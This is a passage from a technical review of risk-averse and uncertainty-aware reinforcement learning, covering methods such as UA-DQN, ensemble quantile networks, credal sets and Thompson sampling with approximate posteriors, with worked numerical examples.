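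The best previous guarantees grew as e^{2βH}. Essakine and Vernade's algorithm matches their lower bound for small ε, apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 1 and G = H = 10, the exponential factor falls from about 485 million to 22,000. If the agent can earn at most 5 in those ten steps, it falls to about 150. Doubling β squares the exponential factor. The algorithm is for environments small enough to describe in a table, but the lower bound applies to any learner that must handle all such environments, including a deep network.

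## Caution about the unknown, and agents that combine both rules

An agent that has never observed a policy fail cannot tell whether the policy is safe or just untested. A risk-averse agent therefore also needs a rule for actions it has little data on. The exploration methods in earlier sections treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason to try an action, but if a mistake would be serious, that uncertainty is also a reason to avoid the action.

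### When an unfamiliar action is worth trying

Suppose an agent can either take 5 coins each turn or pull a new lever. The lever does the same thing every time, and the agent thinks it equally likely that each pull will earn 10 coins or lose 20. The table compares the expected undiscounted total from never pulling the lever with that from pulling it once and then repeating whichever option turned out better.

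| Situation | Never pull | Pull once, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| One turn left | 5 | −5 |
| 100 turns left | 500 | 737.5 |
| 100 turns left, and a bad pull ends the game | 500 | 490 |
| A free trial in an accurate simulator, then 100 turns | 500 | 750 |

With 100 turns left, a bad pull leaves the agent 25 coins worse off than taking the 5 coins, while a good one adds 5 coins to every turn. If a bad pull also ends the game, the agent loses its later earnings too, and pulling is no longer worthwhile. In a simulator, the agent loses no real coins from a bad pull.

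These figures are averages. An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total at α = 0.2 would not pull even in the second row, because its worst cases would bring 475 coins, while never pulling guarantees 500. It would give up a large expected gain to avoid a loss of 25 coins in those cases.

Researchers differ on when an agent should seek out unfamiliar situations and when it should be cautious. In *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, by Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), the agent seeks them out during training. After deployment, unexpectedly high epistemic uncertainty should trigger a warning, and the user may need to collect new data and retrain the agent. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) recommend their exploration method where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. In *One Risk to Rule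 Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) consider settings where any exploration is too costly or dangerous, so the agent has to learn from existing data.

These positions are compatible because they describe different rows of the table. The difficult case is an agent that keeps learning in the real world, where information is still valuable and mistakes have serious consequences.

### UA-DQN's rule

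UA-DQN has a value network and two auxiliary networks, all trained on QR-DQN's targets. For each action, the agent

1. averages the value network's quantiles to get an estimated value μ,
2. compares the two auxiliary networks to estimate the aleatoric and epistemic variances,
3. lowers the estimated value to μ − λσ_aleatoric, and
4. draws a value from a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of βσ²_epistemic.

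It then takes the action with the highest draw. The designer sets the strength of the risk penalty with λ and the amount of exploration with β.

Suppose an action has an estimated value of 3.5, an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1, and the alternative is a guaranteed 3 coins. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the draws have a mean of 3.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 and a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The agent chooses the uncertain action 13% of the time. Without the risk penalty, it would choose it 87% of the time.

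Epistemic uncertainty increases the spread of the draws but does not lower their mean, so the agent is cautious only about randomness it has already detected. It may still try an action it has almost no information about, even if that action could be disastrous. The rule is therefore best suited to training in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### The cliff and the MinAtar games

Clements and colleagues tested the full rule on a grid with two rows and five columns. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The direct route runs along a ledge, where wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off, and a fall restarts the environment. The direct route has an expected return of 4.8, while a longer, safe route always returns 4.

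The value of λ at which the agent should switch routes can be estimated by reconstructing the grid. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses three exposed tiles, and the safe route takes six steps. The agent then crosses the ledge with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, for a return of 6. A fall from the first, second or third tile returns −1, −2 or −3. The mean is about 4.86, close to the reported 4.8, and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The two routes score the same when

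4.86 − 2.8λ = 4

which gives a λ of about 0.3. Clements and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which lowers the ledge's score to about 3.5, so the agent should take the safe route.

Over 30 training runs, the agents behaved as this calculation suggests. QR-DQN fell most often, because it took the ledge and also made random moves. UA-DQN without the risk penalty also took the ledge, but fell only because of the wind. Both versions with the penalty learned to take the safe route, but the one that measured risk by the variance of a single network's quantiles took longer to find it and fell more often than the one that used the two-network estimate.

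Overestimating risk led to more falls because a single undertrained network can make the safe route look risky too. In the reconstruction, even if the agent judged the ledge correctly, a false standard deviation of more than about 1.1 on the safe route would make it prefer the ledge.

The grid is an easy test in two respects. First, a fall only restarts the environment, so the agents could learn about the wind by falling. Second, the safe route avoids a problem from the previous section, that QR-DQN computes its targets as if later choices will be risk-neutral. In the reconstructed grid, an agent that has reached the upper row saves no time by returning to the ledge early, so a risk-neutral agent would also stay on the safe route from there.

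The MinAtar experiments were larger, with five games and ten training runs per agent, but they did not test the combined rule because Clements and colleagues set λ to 0. They chose β = 0.2 from three values on the game Breakout and kept it for the other four games. They also tuned the epsilon-greedy agents' exploration rate on Breakout. UA-DQN clearly outperformed QR-DQN, even though 10–20% of its actions were still non-greedy at the end of training. QR-DQN's scores fell when it took more random actions, so Clements and colleagues conclude that UA-DQN explores at better moments. This may be partly because the draws mostly change the agent's choice when two actions have nearly equal values, so choosing the worse one loses little reward.

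*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* adapts UA-DQN to clinical decision support in critical care as a proof of concept, after demonstrations in grid worlds.

### Exploring in training and holding back afterwards

An agent can also treat epistemic uncertainty differently once training ends. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a simulated truck to cross an intersection where buildings or other objects hide some of the traffic. Their agent, EQN, combines ten implicit quantile networks, each with its own fixed random prior. During training, it explores by using one randomly chosen network per episode, as bootstrapped DQN does.

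After training, the agent averages the networks and picks the action with the highest mean return. It then checks the estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of that action against separate limits. If either estimate exceeds its limit, a backup policy stops the truck before the intersection. If the truck can no longer stop in time, it carries out the agent's original choice.

Hoel and colleagues tested each agent on 1,000 episodes in dense traffic, with five training runs per agent. The simulated cars did not brake for the truck, which made collisions more frequent. The limits in the table are standard deviations.

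| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 and epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

A strict aleatoric limit eliminated collisions but more than doubled the crossing time. Combining the looser aleatoric limit with an epistemic one also eliminated collisions, and lengthened the crossing by less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the agent remains uncertain about them, which would explain why an epistemic limit can help even in familiar traffic.

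They also tested an ensemble without quantiles in unfamiliar traffic, where cars drove at up to 25 metres per second, compared with up to 15 in training. Collisions rose sharply with the cars' speed when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. A strict limit cut collisions almost to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross before time ran out.

This approach depends on having a safe fallback. A truck can usually wait at an intersection, but a doctor who postpones a treatment may harm the patient. The two estimates can also omit part of the total variance, because EQN takes its aleatoric term from Clements and colleagues' split and its epistemic term from the law of total variance. For the earlier lever that either always pays 5 coins or pays 0 or 10 at random, they add up to only half of the total variance, and the other half is uncertainty about whether the payment varies.

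UA-DDPG, the agent that Kanazawa and colleagues built, explores more aggressively than Thompson sampling. It controls continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, with several actors that propose actions and several critics that estimate return distributions. To explore, it starts from the best proposed action and moves in the direction that increases the critics' disagreement fastest. It uses its networks to evaluate several points along that line, then takes the action with the most disagreement, whatever its estimated value. The probability of such a step falls steadily during training to a fixed minimum. The actors can learn to maximise a risk-averse score such as CVaR. After training, the agent stops exploring and can report both kinds of uncertainty to a human.

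On the simulated robot Hopper, the risk-averse version averaged a return of 1,742 over 20 runs, compared with 1,111 for DDPG, the standard method it extends. A risk-neutral version averaged 1,675, so most of the gain did not come from risk aversion. The difference between the two versions is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

In a simulated power grid, UA-DDPG learned much faster at first, with a return of −48 after 4,800 steps compared with −123 for DDPG. But by step 15,000, DDPG had reached −27 and UA-DDPG was at −46. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that exploring by epistemic uncertainty may be harder in random environments. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a distributional version of DDPG without this kind of exploration also got worse late in training. UA-DDPG was risk-neutral in this test, so the result is not evidence about combining exploration with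 risk aversion.

### Optimistic search for a cautious policy

Keramati and colleagues give the agent a cautious goal, maximising CVaR, but have it search for the best policy optimistically. For each action, the agent shifts part of the probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return. The amount it shifts is

c / √n

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant.

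Suppose a lever has paid nothing on 20% of pulls and 5 coins on the rest, and the highest possible payment is 10. At α = 0.25, its CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.05 × 5)/0.25 = 1. After 25 pulls with c = 0.5, the agent shifts a probability of 0.1 from 0 coins to 10, which raises the CVaR to 3. After 2,500 pulls, it shifts only 0.01, and the CVaR is 1.2. The agent is therefore optimistic about an unfamiliar lever but becomes more cautious as evidence of bad outcomes accumulates.

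Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy in a small environment, the estimates converge and, if c is large enough, are very likely to be at least as high as the true CVaR. They do not prove that the agent finds the best policy. In large environments, the agent cannot count its visits directly, so it estimates n using a separate density model that measures how familiar a state and action are.

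The main test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses after meals. Keramati and colleagues tuned the method on one simulated patient and tested it on three others, with ten runs each. They compared the method with the same algorithm using epsilon-greedy exploration and measured how often a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low during learning.

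| Simulated patient | Epsilon-greedy | Optimistic search |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% of episodes | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues attribute the reduction to learning a safe policy sooner, though some of it may come from avoiding epsilon-greedy's random doses. Either way, an agent that seeks out the unknown can do less harm over the whole of training than one that explores at random. This does not make the approach safe for a real patient, because nothing stops the optimistic agent from giving a catastrophic first dose.

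### Pessimism that fades with experience

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and make the agent pessimistic about what it does not know. The agent keeps a posterior over possible environments M and values each state by

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_M [ r_M(s,a) + γ E_M[V(s′)] ]

The agent averages over random outcomes within each possible environment and applies CVaR only across environments. It is therefore averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty, the reverse of UA-DQN's risk penalty.

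Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed policy, the average underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. For example, suppose a lever has paid 6 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between pulls. After n pulls, the agent's posterior for the average payment has a standard deviation of 5/√n. The mean of the worst 10% of this posterior is about 6 − 8.8/√n, which is 4.2 after 25 pulls and passes 5 after about 77.

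If the alternative is a certain 5 coins, an agent that has pulled the lever 25 times will take the coins, learn nothing more about the lever and never reach 77 pulls. Wang and Zhou avoid this problem by estimating CVaR from a small number of posterior draws, so that chance sometimes makes the lever look better. To estimate CVaR for the worst 10% in a bandit problem, the agent draws ten plausible averages for each lever and uses the lowest. After 25 pulls, all ten draws exceed 5 about 18% of the time, so the agent still tries the lever occasionally. Thompson sampling, which uses a single draw, would choose it 84% of the time.

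Experiments with the method used a version of Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent slides around on ice and may fall into one of four holes. They varied the probability of escaping from a hole on each attempt, which made mistakes easier or harder to reverse. The best setting was less pessimistic when escape was easier. When the probability was 0.1, the most pessimistic setting, based on the worst 1% of the posterior, had the lowest regret. At 0.2, the best setting used the worst 10%, and at 0.6 and 0.8, it used the worst 20%.

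Settings based on the worst 50%, 20% and 10% all had lower regret than Thompson sampling, even though regret measures average reward and does not give bad outcomes extra weight. Pessimism can therefore help a risk-neutral agent with little data, because it discourages experiments that could greatly reduce reward. The advantage may not last, since in a bandit test the agent that used the worst 10% had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. Extreme pessimism also takes more computation. The worst-1% setting took 253 seconds on Frozen Lake, compared with 34 for the worst 10% and 10 for Thompson sampling.

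Wang and Zhou could prove a regret bound for sequential problems only after adding an exploration bonus, which makes the agent partly optimistic. The bound does not cover the agent they tested on Frozen Lake.

### Learning from data that cannot grow

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so exploration has no benefit because the agent never sees the results. Optimism can also do serious damage. An agent that searches for the best policy in a learned model will tend to find places where the model overestimates how well it will do, and these are often places with little data.

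Depeweg and colleagues address this problem with the Bayesian neural network from *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. The agent uses the network to simulate many possible futures and looks for the policy with the lowest value of

E[C] + Σₜ √( b² Var_W(E[cₜ | W]) + g² E_W[Var(cₜ | W)] )

where C is the total cost, cₜ the cost at step t and W the network's weights. The first term under the root is epistemic. If the true environment is as likely as any other draw from the posterior, this term equals the expected squared error in the model's prediction of the average cost, which the paper calls model bias. The second term measures the noise. The designer can weigh the two separately through b and g.

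The criterion adds up the risks of individual steps, which is stricter than penalising the risk of the total cost. Suppose the first step costs 5 or 15 with equal probability, and the second costs whatever makes the total 20. The total is certain, but the cost of each step has a standard deviation of 5, so the penalty is 10 when b = g = 1.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators, using training data from a controller that had explored only a narrow range of states. The best balance between the two penalties differed between the simulators. On a benchmark modelled on industrial machinery, penalising only epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off between cost and model bias. A policy trained without any penalty performed well in the model, but its real costs began to exceed the predicted ones after about 20 steps. The epistemic penalty brought predictions closer to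 reality and lowered the real costs. On a wind turbine simulator, a strong noise penalty (g = 7.5) gave the best results, probably because turbulence has a large effect on costs in noisy states.

These comparisons used average cost and model bias, so they do not show how well the noise penalty prevented the worst outcomes.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) account for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty cautiously, without using a prior. They represent epistemic uncertainty by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. The agent evaluates each choice under the worst distribution in the set, using CVaR to account for bad outcomes that could occur by chance under that distribution.

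Suppose a car has crossed a dangerous-looking stretch of road k times without crashing. The best estimate of the crash probability is zero. The credal set also includes every probability p that explains the data at least, say, 5% as well as this estimate, which means

(1 − p)^k ≥ 0.05

After five crossings, a crash probability of up to 45% is still plausible. After 100 crossings, the limit is about 3%.

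Löhr and colleagues tested this in a small offline driving task. A short route crosses three hazard cells and has a better expected reward than a safe detour, but 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The dataset contains k observations of each hazard cell and many observations of every other cell. They compared three agents:

- An agent that maximised its expected reward under the best estimates always took the short route.
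- An agent that maximised CVaR under the best estimates took the short route as long as the data contained no crash.
- An agent that maximised CVaR over the credal set always took the detour and never crashed.

If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%. With five observations per cell, about one dataset in five would contain no crash, and the agent that relies on best estimates would have no reason to be careful. Only the credal set protects the agent in these cases, when the risk has not appeared in the data.

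The task favours pessimism, however, because the only unfamiliar cells are dangerous. If they had been safe, the credal agent would have taken the detour unnecessarily until it had enough data to rule out a serious risk. The agent counts crashes in each cell, so the test does not show how well the method works with a deep network's estimates. Löhr and colleagues use a network to classify images, and measure how much training data lies near a new image in the network's internal features.

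The same choice between curiosity and pessimism arises when developers train a language model with a learned reward model. Suppose three reward networks score one response 4, 5 and 6, and another 2, 6 and 13. The second response has the higher average, 7 compared with 5, but its standard deviation is about 4.5, compared with 0.8 for the first. If the developers can ask a human rater, the second response is worth checking, and two of the three networks score it higher. If they are about to train the language model on these scores without further feedback, they can subtract one standard deviation from each average, which gives 4.2 for the first and 2.5 for the second. This penalty steers the language model away from responses whose high scores may be errors, but it gives no protection when all the networks make the same error, because their scores then agree.

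### One risk measure or two

Depeweg and colleagues' criterion, UA-DQN and EQN all need separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues argue that a risk-averse offline agent doesn't need to distinguish them. Their algorithm, 1R2R, learns a model of the environment from the dataset and applies a single risk measure to both uncertainties. The agent therefore stays close to the data, where epistemic uncertainty is lower, and avoids gambles, where aleatoric uncertainty is high. Earlier methods for risk-sensitive offline learning used a separate technique for each of these two goals. In Rigter and colleagues' experiments, 1R2R was competitive on deterministic benchmarks and outperformed existing methods on risk-sensitive objectives in stochastic environments.

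The argument is strongest for a single decision. An agent that needs 3 coins at once has the same chance of failure whether a lever pays 10 coins on half of its pulls or is equally likely to be one that always pays 10 or one that never pays. A joint measure also avoids relying on separate estimates of the two uncertainties, which are often poor. If a network mistakes epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric, UA-DQN may stop exploring an action it should try, but the mistake would not change the behaviour of an agent that penalises the total. Both kinds of agent fail if the network underestimates the total.

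The case for treating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately is clearest when the agent can still learn, because a single penalty on total uncertainty would discourage the experiments that could reduce the epistemic part. Even offline, a designer may have good reason to weigh the two differently, as the industrial and wind turbine tests suggest. Löhr and colleagues therefore use one setting for how much bad luck to guard against and another for how many distributions to consider plausible. *One Risk to Rule Them All* suggests that future versions of its method could adjust the aversion to each source independently.

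Repeated decisions provide another reason, because over 100 pulls randomness largely cancels out but ignorance of a fixed payment does not. If a lever has a 50% chance of paying 10 coins on each pull, the worst 20% of totals average about 430 coins. If it always pays the same unknown amount, either 10 coins or nothing, they average 0. Static CVaR, which is applied once to the total, distinguishes the two cases, but nested CVaR at α = 0.2 gives both a score of 0. 1R2R uses a nested measure, and Rigter and colleagues list switching to a static one as future work.

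## Thompson sampling with an inaccurate posterior

The regret bounds for Thompson sampling assume draws from the exact posterior, which deep networks can only approximate. If the approximation is too wide, the agent keeps trying actions it should have ruled out. If it is too narrow, the agent dismisses actions it has hardly tried, and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

### Too wide and too narrow

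*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) demonstrates both errors in a bandit with two actions. The better action has a mean reward of 0.6 and the worse one 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent starts with a misleading prior, with a mean of 0.1 for the better action and 0.9 for the worse, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Phan and colleagues compared an agent that sampled from the exact posterior with one that multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 and another that multiplied it by 0.3. Over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both had higher average regret than the exact agent, the first because it explored too much and the second because it explored too little.

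The probabilities below follow from the set-up, if the observed averages equal the true means.

| | Narrow (× 0.3) | Exact | Wide (× 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action in the first round | 0.008% | 13% | 40% |
| Picks the better action after many tries of the worse one only | 0.4% | 21% | 43% |
| Picks the worse action after 50 tries of each | almost never | 0.8% | 29% |

The wide agent quickly overcomes the misleading prior, but then keeps choosing the worse action long after the data are sufficient to show which action is better. It needs about 20 times as much data as the exact agent to become equally decisive, because 4.5² is about 20.

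The narrow agent soon learns that the worse action gives an average reward of about 0.5, not 0.9. But its estimate for the better action stays at 0.1 until it tries that action. The chance of this is 0.4% per round, so the first try takes about 260 rounds on average, longer than the whole simulation. A low reward on that try can prolong the mistake. If the reward is only 0.3, the chance of a second try falls to about 1 in 45,000 per round, compared with 11% for the exact agent.

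Phan and colleagues also let one agent choose actions while another collected the data. The narrow agent's regret fell significantly when it used the exact agent's data, so it had lacked good data of its own. The wide agent's regret barely changed, because it makes poor choices even with good data.

This explains why a little forced exploration reduced regret only for the narrow agent. Phan and colleagues made each agent pick an action at random with probability 1/t in round t, or about five times in 100 rounds. In a bandit with 50 actions, forced exploration also reduced the regret of a five-member ensemble and of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

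### When a small error causes linear regret

Whether an approximation counts as accurate depends on how one measures the error. Phan and colleagues use a family of measures called alpha-divergences. For an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, the member with index a is

D_a(p, q) = [ 1 − ∫ p^a q^(1−a) ] / [ a(1 − a) ]

The family includes, as limits, the two widely used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. At a = 1, the divergence is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is large when q leaves out plausible values. At a = 0, it is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, and it is large when q includes implausible values. Either can be small when the other is large.

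Suppose the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on one action being better, and an approximation moves 9.5% of the probability to values under which the other action is better. The divergence at a = 1 is at most 0.1, but the agent picks the worse action in at least 9.5% of rounds, however long it runs. If the mean rewards differ by 0.1, it loses about 95 units of reward every 10,000 rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that such approximations exist for every a above 0, however small the permitted error. Regret can then grow linearly, so the average loss per round never approaches zero.

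The measure at a = 0 would detect that error but can miss a posterior that is too narrow. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the wrong ranking of two actions, and trying the worse one reveals nothing about the difference between them. If the approximation leaves out the remaining 10%, the agent always picks the worse action. The error stays at −log 0.9, about 0.105, because the agent never collects evidence about the ranking. Phan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible for every a below 1.

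For a of 0 or less, forced exploration restores sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round approaches zero, even if the constant error is very large. The random choices must become rare, but their expected total must grow without limit, as happens when the agent explores at a rate of 1/t. These choices make the exact posterior converge on the right ranking, and because the error is bounded, the approximation converges on it too. For example, if the exact posterior gives the wrong ranking a probability of one in a million, an agent with an error of 1 at a = 0 can pick the worse action up to about 9.5% of the time. At one in a trillion, this falls to about 4%.

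Even if the posterior's error shrinks with experience, it may shrink too slowly to keep regret low. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two actions whose mean rewards are 1 and 0. After n tries of the worse action, the agent draws a value of 2 for it with probability n^−c, and otherwise draws from the exact posterior. Regret over T rounds then grows at least as fast as T^(1−c), so logarithmic regret requires an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

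Even if the probability of a false draw shrinks as 1/n, it shrinks too slowly in this example, because n counts only tries of the worse action. By a rough calculation, false draws alone lead to about 140 tries of the worse action in 10,000 rounds, and that total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T.

In the same paper, Mazumdar and colleagues also prove that Thompson sampling with a Langevin sampler has logarithmic regret when the rewards and priors meet certain smoothness and shape conditions. The sampler starts each round from the previous sample, so the number of steps per round does not have to grow. However, the proof requires a posterior that is deliberately too wide. In the simplest case, with one unknown parameter, its variance is eight times that of the exact posterior. The extra width lets the agent draw a high value for the best action even after a few unlucky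 rewards.

### Bounding the error in both directions

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, limit two divergences, one with a above 1 and the other with a below 0. Together, these limits prevent the approximation from ruling out plausible values or giving much weight to nearly impossible ones. For example, if the divergences at a = 2 and a = −1 are both at most 1, an event with a probability of 10% under the exact posterior must have a probability of at least 0.3% under the approximation, and an event with an exact probability of 1 in 10,000 can have an approximate probability of at most 1.7%.

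When both divergences are limited, Huang and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for any constant error, even a large one. The proof covers bandits whose actions either succeed or fail. Instead of using Thompson sampling, the agent in the proof computes a high quantile of each action's approximate posterior and takes the action with the highest quantile. They also show that if only one divergence is limited, either this algorithm or Thompson sampling can have linear regret.

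The linear-regret theorems describe worst cases, in which the approximation errs in a particular harmful way in every round. In the example with two actions, the wide agent has a constant divergence of about 2 at a = 1, yet its regret grows more slowly as the data accumulate. Phan and colleagues stress that their theorems do not rule out low regret, and Huang and colleagues say that theirs do not imply failure on average. Still, a small value of one error measure does not guarantee good exploration.

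Several later methods also have guarantees. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists bandit methods based on Langevin steps, other random sampling schemes and variational inference. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) extends sublinear regret guarantees to Langevin posterior sampling in reinforcement learning for a broad class of distributions, but notes that approximate samplers generally lack such guarantees.

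### An early comparison of neural networks

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested how much the choice of approximation matters in practice. They used contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice, but its choices do not affect the next situation. Eight problems came from real datasets. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. They ran each method 50 times, with the data in a different order each time, and tested most methods both with settings chosen in advance and with settings tuned on one of two datasets.

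The table shows results for the untuned settings. Regret is a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, and rank is the position among more than 50 variants, averaged across problems.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
| NeuralLinear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 |
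| Greedy network | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Alpha-divergence method | 46.6 | 54.2 | 19.3 | 44.3 |

NeuralLinear trains an ordinary network, then applies Bayesian linear regression to the features in its last hidden layer. The features may be imperfect, but the agent can compute the uncertainty about the linear weights exactly at every step. The method combined the linear model's main strength, reliable uncertainty, with the network's ability to learn complicated patterns, and it was easy to tune.

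The greedy network did better than several Bayesian methods, and Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of training often provided enough exploration. They therefore designed a harder test, the wheel bandit, in which each situation is a random point in a disc. A safe action gives an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. Four other actions usually give 1, but near the edge of the disc one of them gives 50. If the reward of 50 is available only beyond 95% of the radius, about 10% of situations offer it, and the agent has to try the right action in one of them to discover it.

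NeuralLinear was probably the best method on the wheel, performing almost ten times better than the greedy network. Bootstrapped networks failed to solve it, and untuned dropout did worse than the greedy network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped networks mostly ranked the safe action highest, so the agent kept choosing it. This resembles the narrow agent's failure in Phan and colleagues' example.

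Incomplete training contributed more to variational inference's poor results than the method's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. Riquelme and colleagues applied variational inference to a linear model, for which they could also compute the ideal variational solution. More training brought the approximation closer to that solution, and the effect of training was far larger than the difference between the ideal solution and the exact posterior. The agent had to act on uncertainty estimates that were still being fitted, whereas in supervised learning one can wait for training to finish.

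A second linear experiment showed that a posterior that is too narrow can outperform the exact one. Calculating how all the weights vary together takes a lot of computation, so many approximations treat them as independent. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, so the data determine their sum much more precisely than their difference. One approximation keeps each weight's variance. Another, used in variational inference, gives each weight the variance it would have if the other were known.

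| | Exact | Keeps each variance | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Variance of the difference | 3.8 | 2 | 0.38 |

Keeping each variance makes the sum ten times too uncertain, so the agent often acts on combinations that the data have ruled out. In bandits with 20 actions, Riquelme and colleagues found that this approximation had severe regret as the number of weights grew from 15 to 30, while the variational one did slightly better than the exact posterior. Beating the exact posterior does not contradict the regret guarantees, which limit how fast regret grows but do not make Thompson sampling the best possible rule. For example, Thompson sampling ignores how many rounds remain, so it may explore more than a short task justifies.

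### Cooling the posterior in deep Q-learning

Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found in *Priors Matter* that a narrower posterior also helps in deep Q-learning. They changed its width by raising the posterior density to the power of 1/temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and lower temperatures make it narrower. This multiplies the variance of a normal distribution by the temperature, so Phan and colleagues' narrow agent in effect used a temperature of 0.09, and Mazumdar and colleagues' proof uses 8 in its simplest case.

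If the prior and the assumed noise are right and the agent can sample accurately, a temperature of 1 should give the best predictions on average. But in supervised learning, researchers had already found that neural networks often predict better at lower temperatures, which they call the cold posterior effect. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), this effect suggests that the Bayesian model itself may be misspecified.

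Van der Vaart and colleagues' agent has ten networks, each trained with noisy gradient steps that sample from the posterior. It picks one network, acts greedily on it for several steps, then picks again. At a temperature of 0, the sampling noise disappears, and each network becomes a point estimate that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The networks' outputs can still differ, because training may lead them to different solutions.

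Lower temperatures clearly produced higher returns on four MinAtar games with 50 seeds, even in Breakout, where van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the agent at a temperature of 1. MinAtar might reward accurate play more than exploration, so they also tested the agents on the Deep Sea exploration grid. Across 40 seeds and 200,000 games per run, the ensemble of point estimates again did better than the agent that sampled from the full posterior.

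### Are the assumed errors realistic?

A Bayesian agent has to assume a distribution for its prediction errors. In deep Q-learning, these are temporal-difference errors, the differences between an action's estimated value and its bootstrapped target. Minimising the squared errors amounts to assuming a normal distribution, and most Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning make that assumption.

Van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents in 19 environments and statistically tested how the errors were distributed at the end of training. The test ruled out a normal distribution in every environment. It also ruled out a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails and which other researchers had proposed as a better fit. Both failed even with the best-fitting mean and scale for each environment, although an agent normally has to assume the scale in advance.

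Each test used 8,192 errors, enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point in the cumulative probabilities, so the rejections alone do not show that the normal distribution is a poor approximation. The plots are more informative. They show that the error distributions had very different shapes across environments, even after rescaling, so no single alternative to the normal distribution is likely to suit every task.

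One reason is that temporal-difference errors are not independent measurement noise. In a deterministic environment, a perfect agent would have no errors. Rewards may also be zero on most steps, and the estimates for two successive states depend on many of the same future rewards. The distribution of errors also changes as the agent learns.

To test whether a realistic distribution would help, van der Vaart and colleagues trained an agent on each MinAtar game, fitted a flexible distribution to its errors and gave that distribution to a new Bayesian agent. The method is impractical because it requires an agent that has already learned the game, and it also made training worse. With ten seeds, the new agent learned nothing in Asterix and did much worse in the other games than an agent that assumed normal errors and used an improved prior.

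They attribute the failure to the error distribution's two roles. It determines how strongly the data narrow the posterior, and it also defines the loss function that trains the network. In Breakout, the fitted distribution had a sharp peak because a trained agent makes mostly small errors. A new agent's errors are larger and more varied, and they can produce very large gradients under the loss that this distribution defines.

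In the three games where the agents learned, the agent with a temperature of 1 now outperformed the agent with a temperature of 0. Van der Vaart and colleagues conclude that realistic error distributions remove the cold posterior effect. This result is weak support for a practical remedy, because both agents did worse than before.

### Better priors for the weights

Changing the prior was more successful. Bayesian deep Q-learning usually gives each weight a normal prior, mostly for convenience. Van der Vaart and colleagues trained networks in 18 environments and found that the second-layer weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted them much better.

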